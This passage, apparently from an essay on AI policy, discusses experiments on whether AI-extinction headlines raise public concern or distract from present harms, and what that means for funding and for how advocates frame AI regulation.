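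The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction from those harms, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect.

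So the experiments are good evidence against a large, immediate effect on public opinion. They don't measure the effect of years of such headlines, and they compared extinction with present harms, not misalignment with state competition. Concern about two problems can also grow at the same time, but under a fixed budget, spending more on one leaves less for the other. An official who reads about extinction might worry as much as before about biased software and still move money away from addressing it.

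Public concern can affect how much money there is to divide. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. If they are right, a campaigner who considers misalignment the greatest danger might win more support for regulating AI by talking about unemployment. But the resulting laws might address only unemployment.
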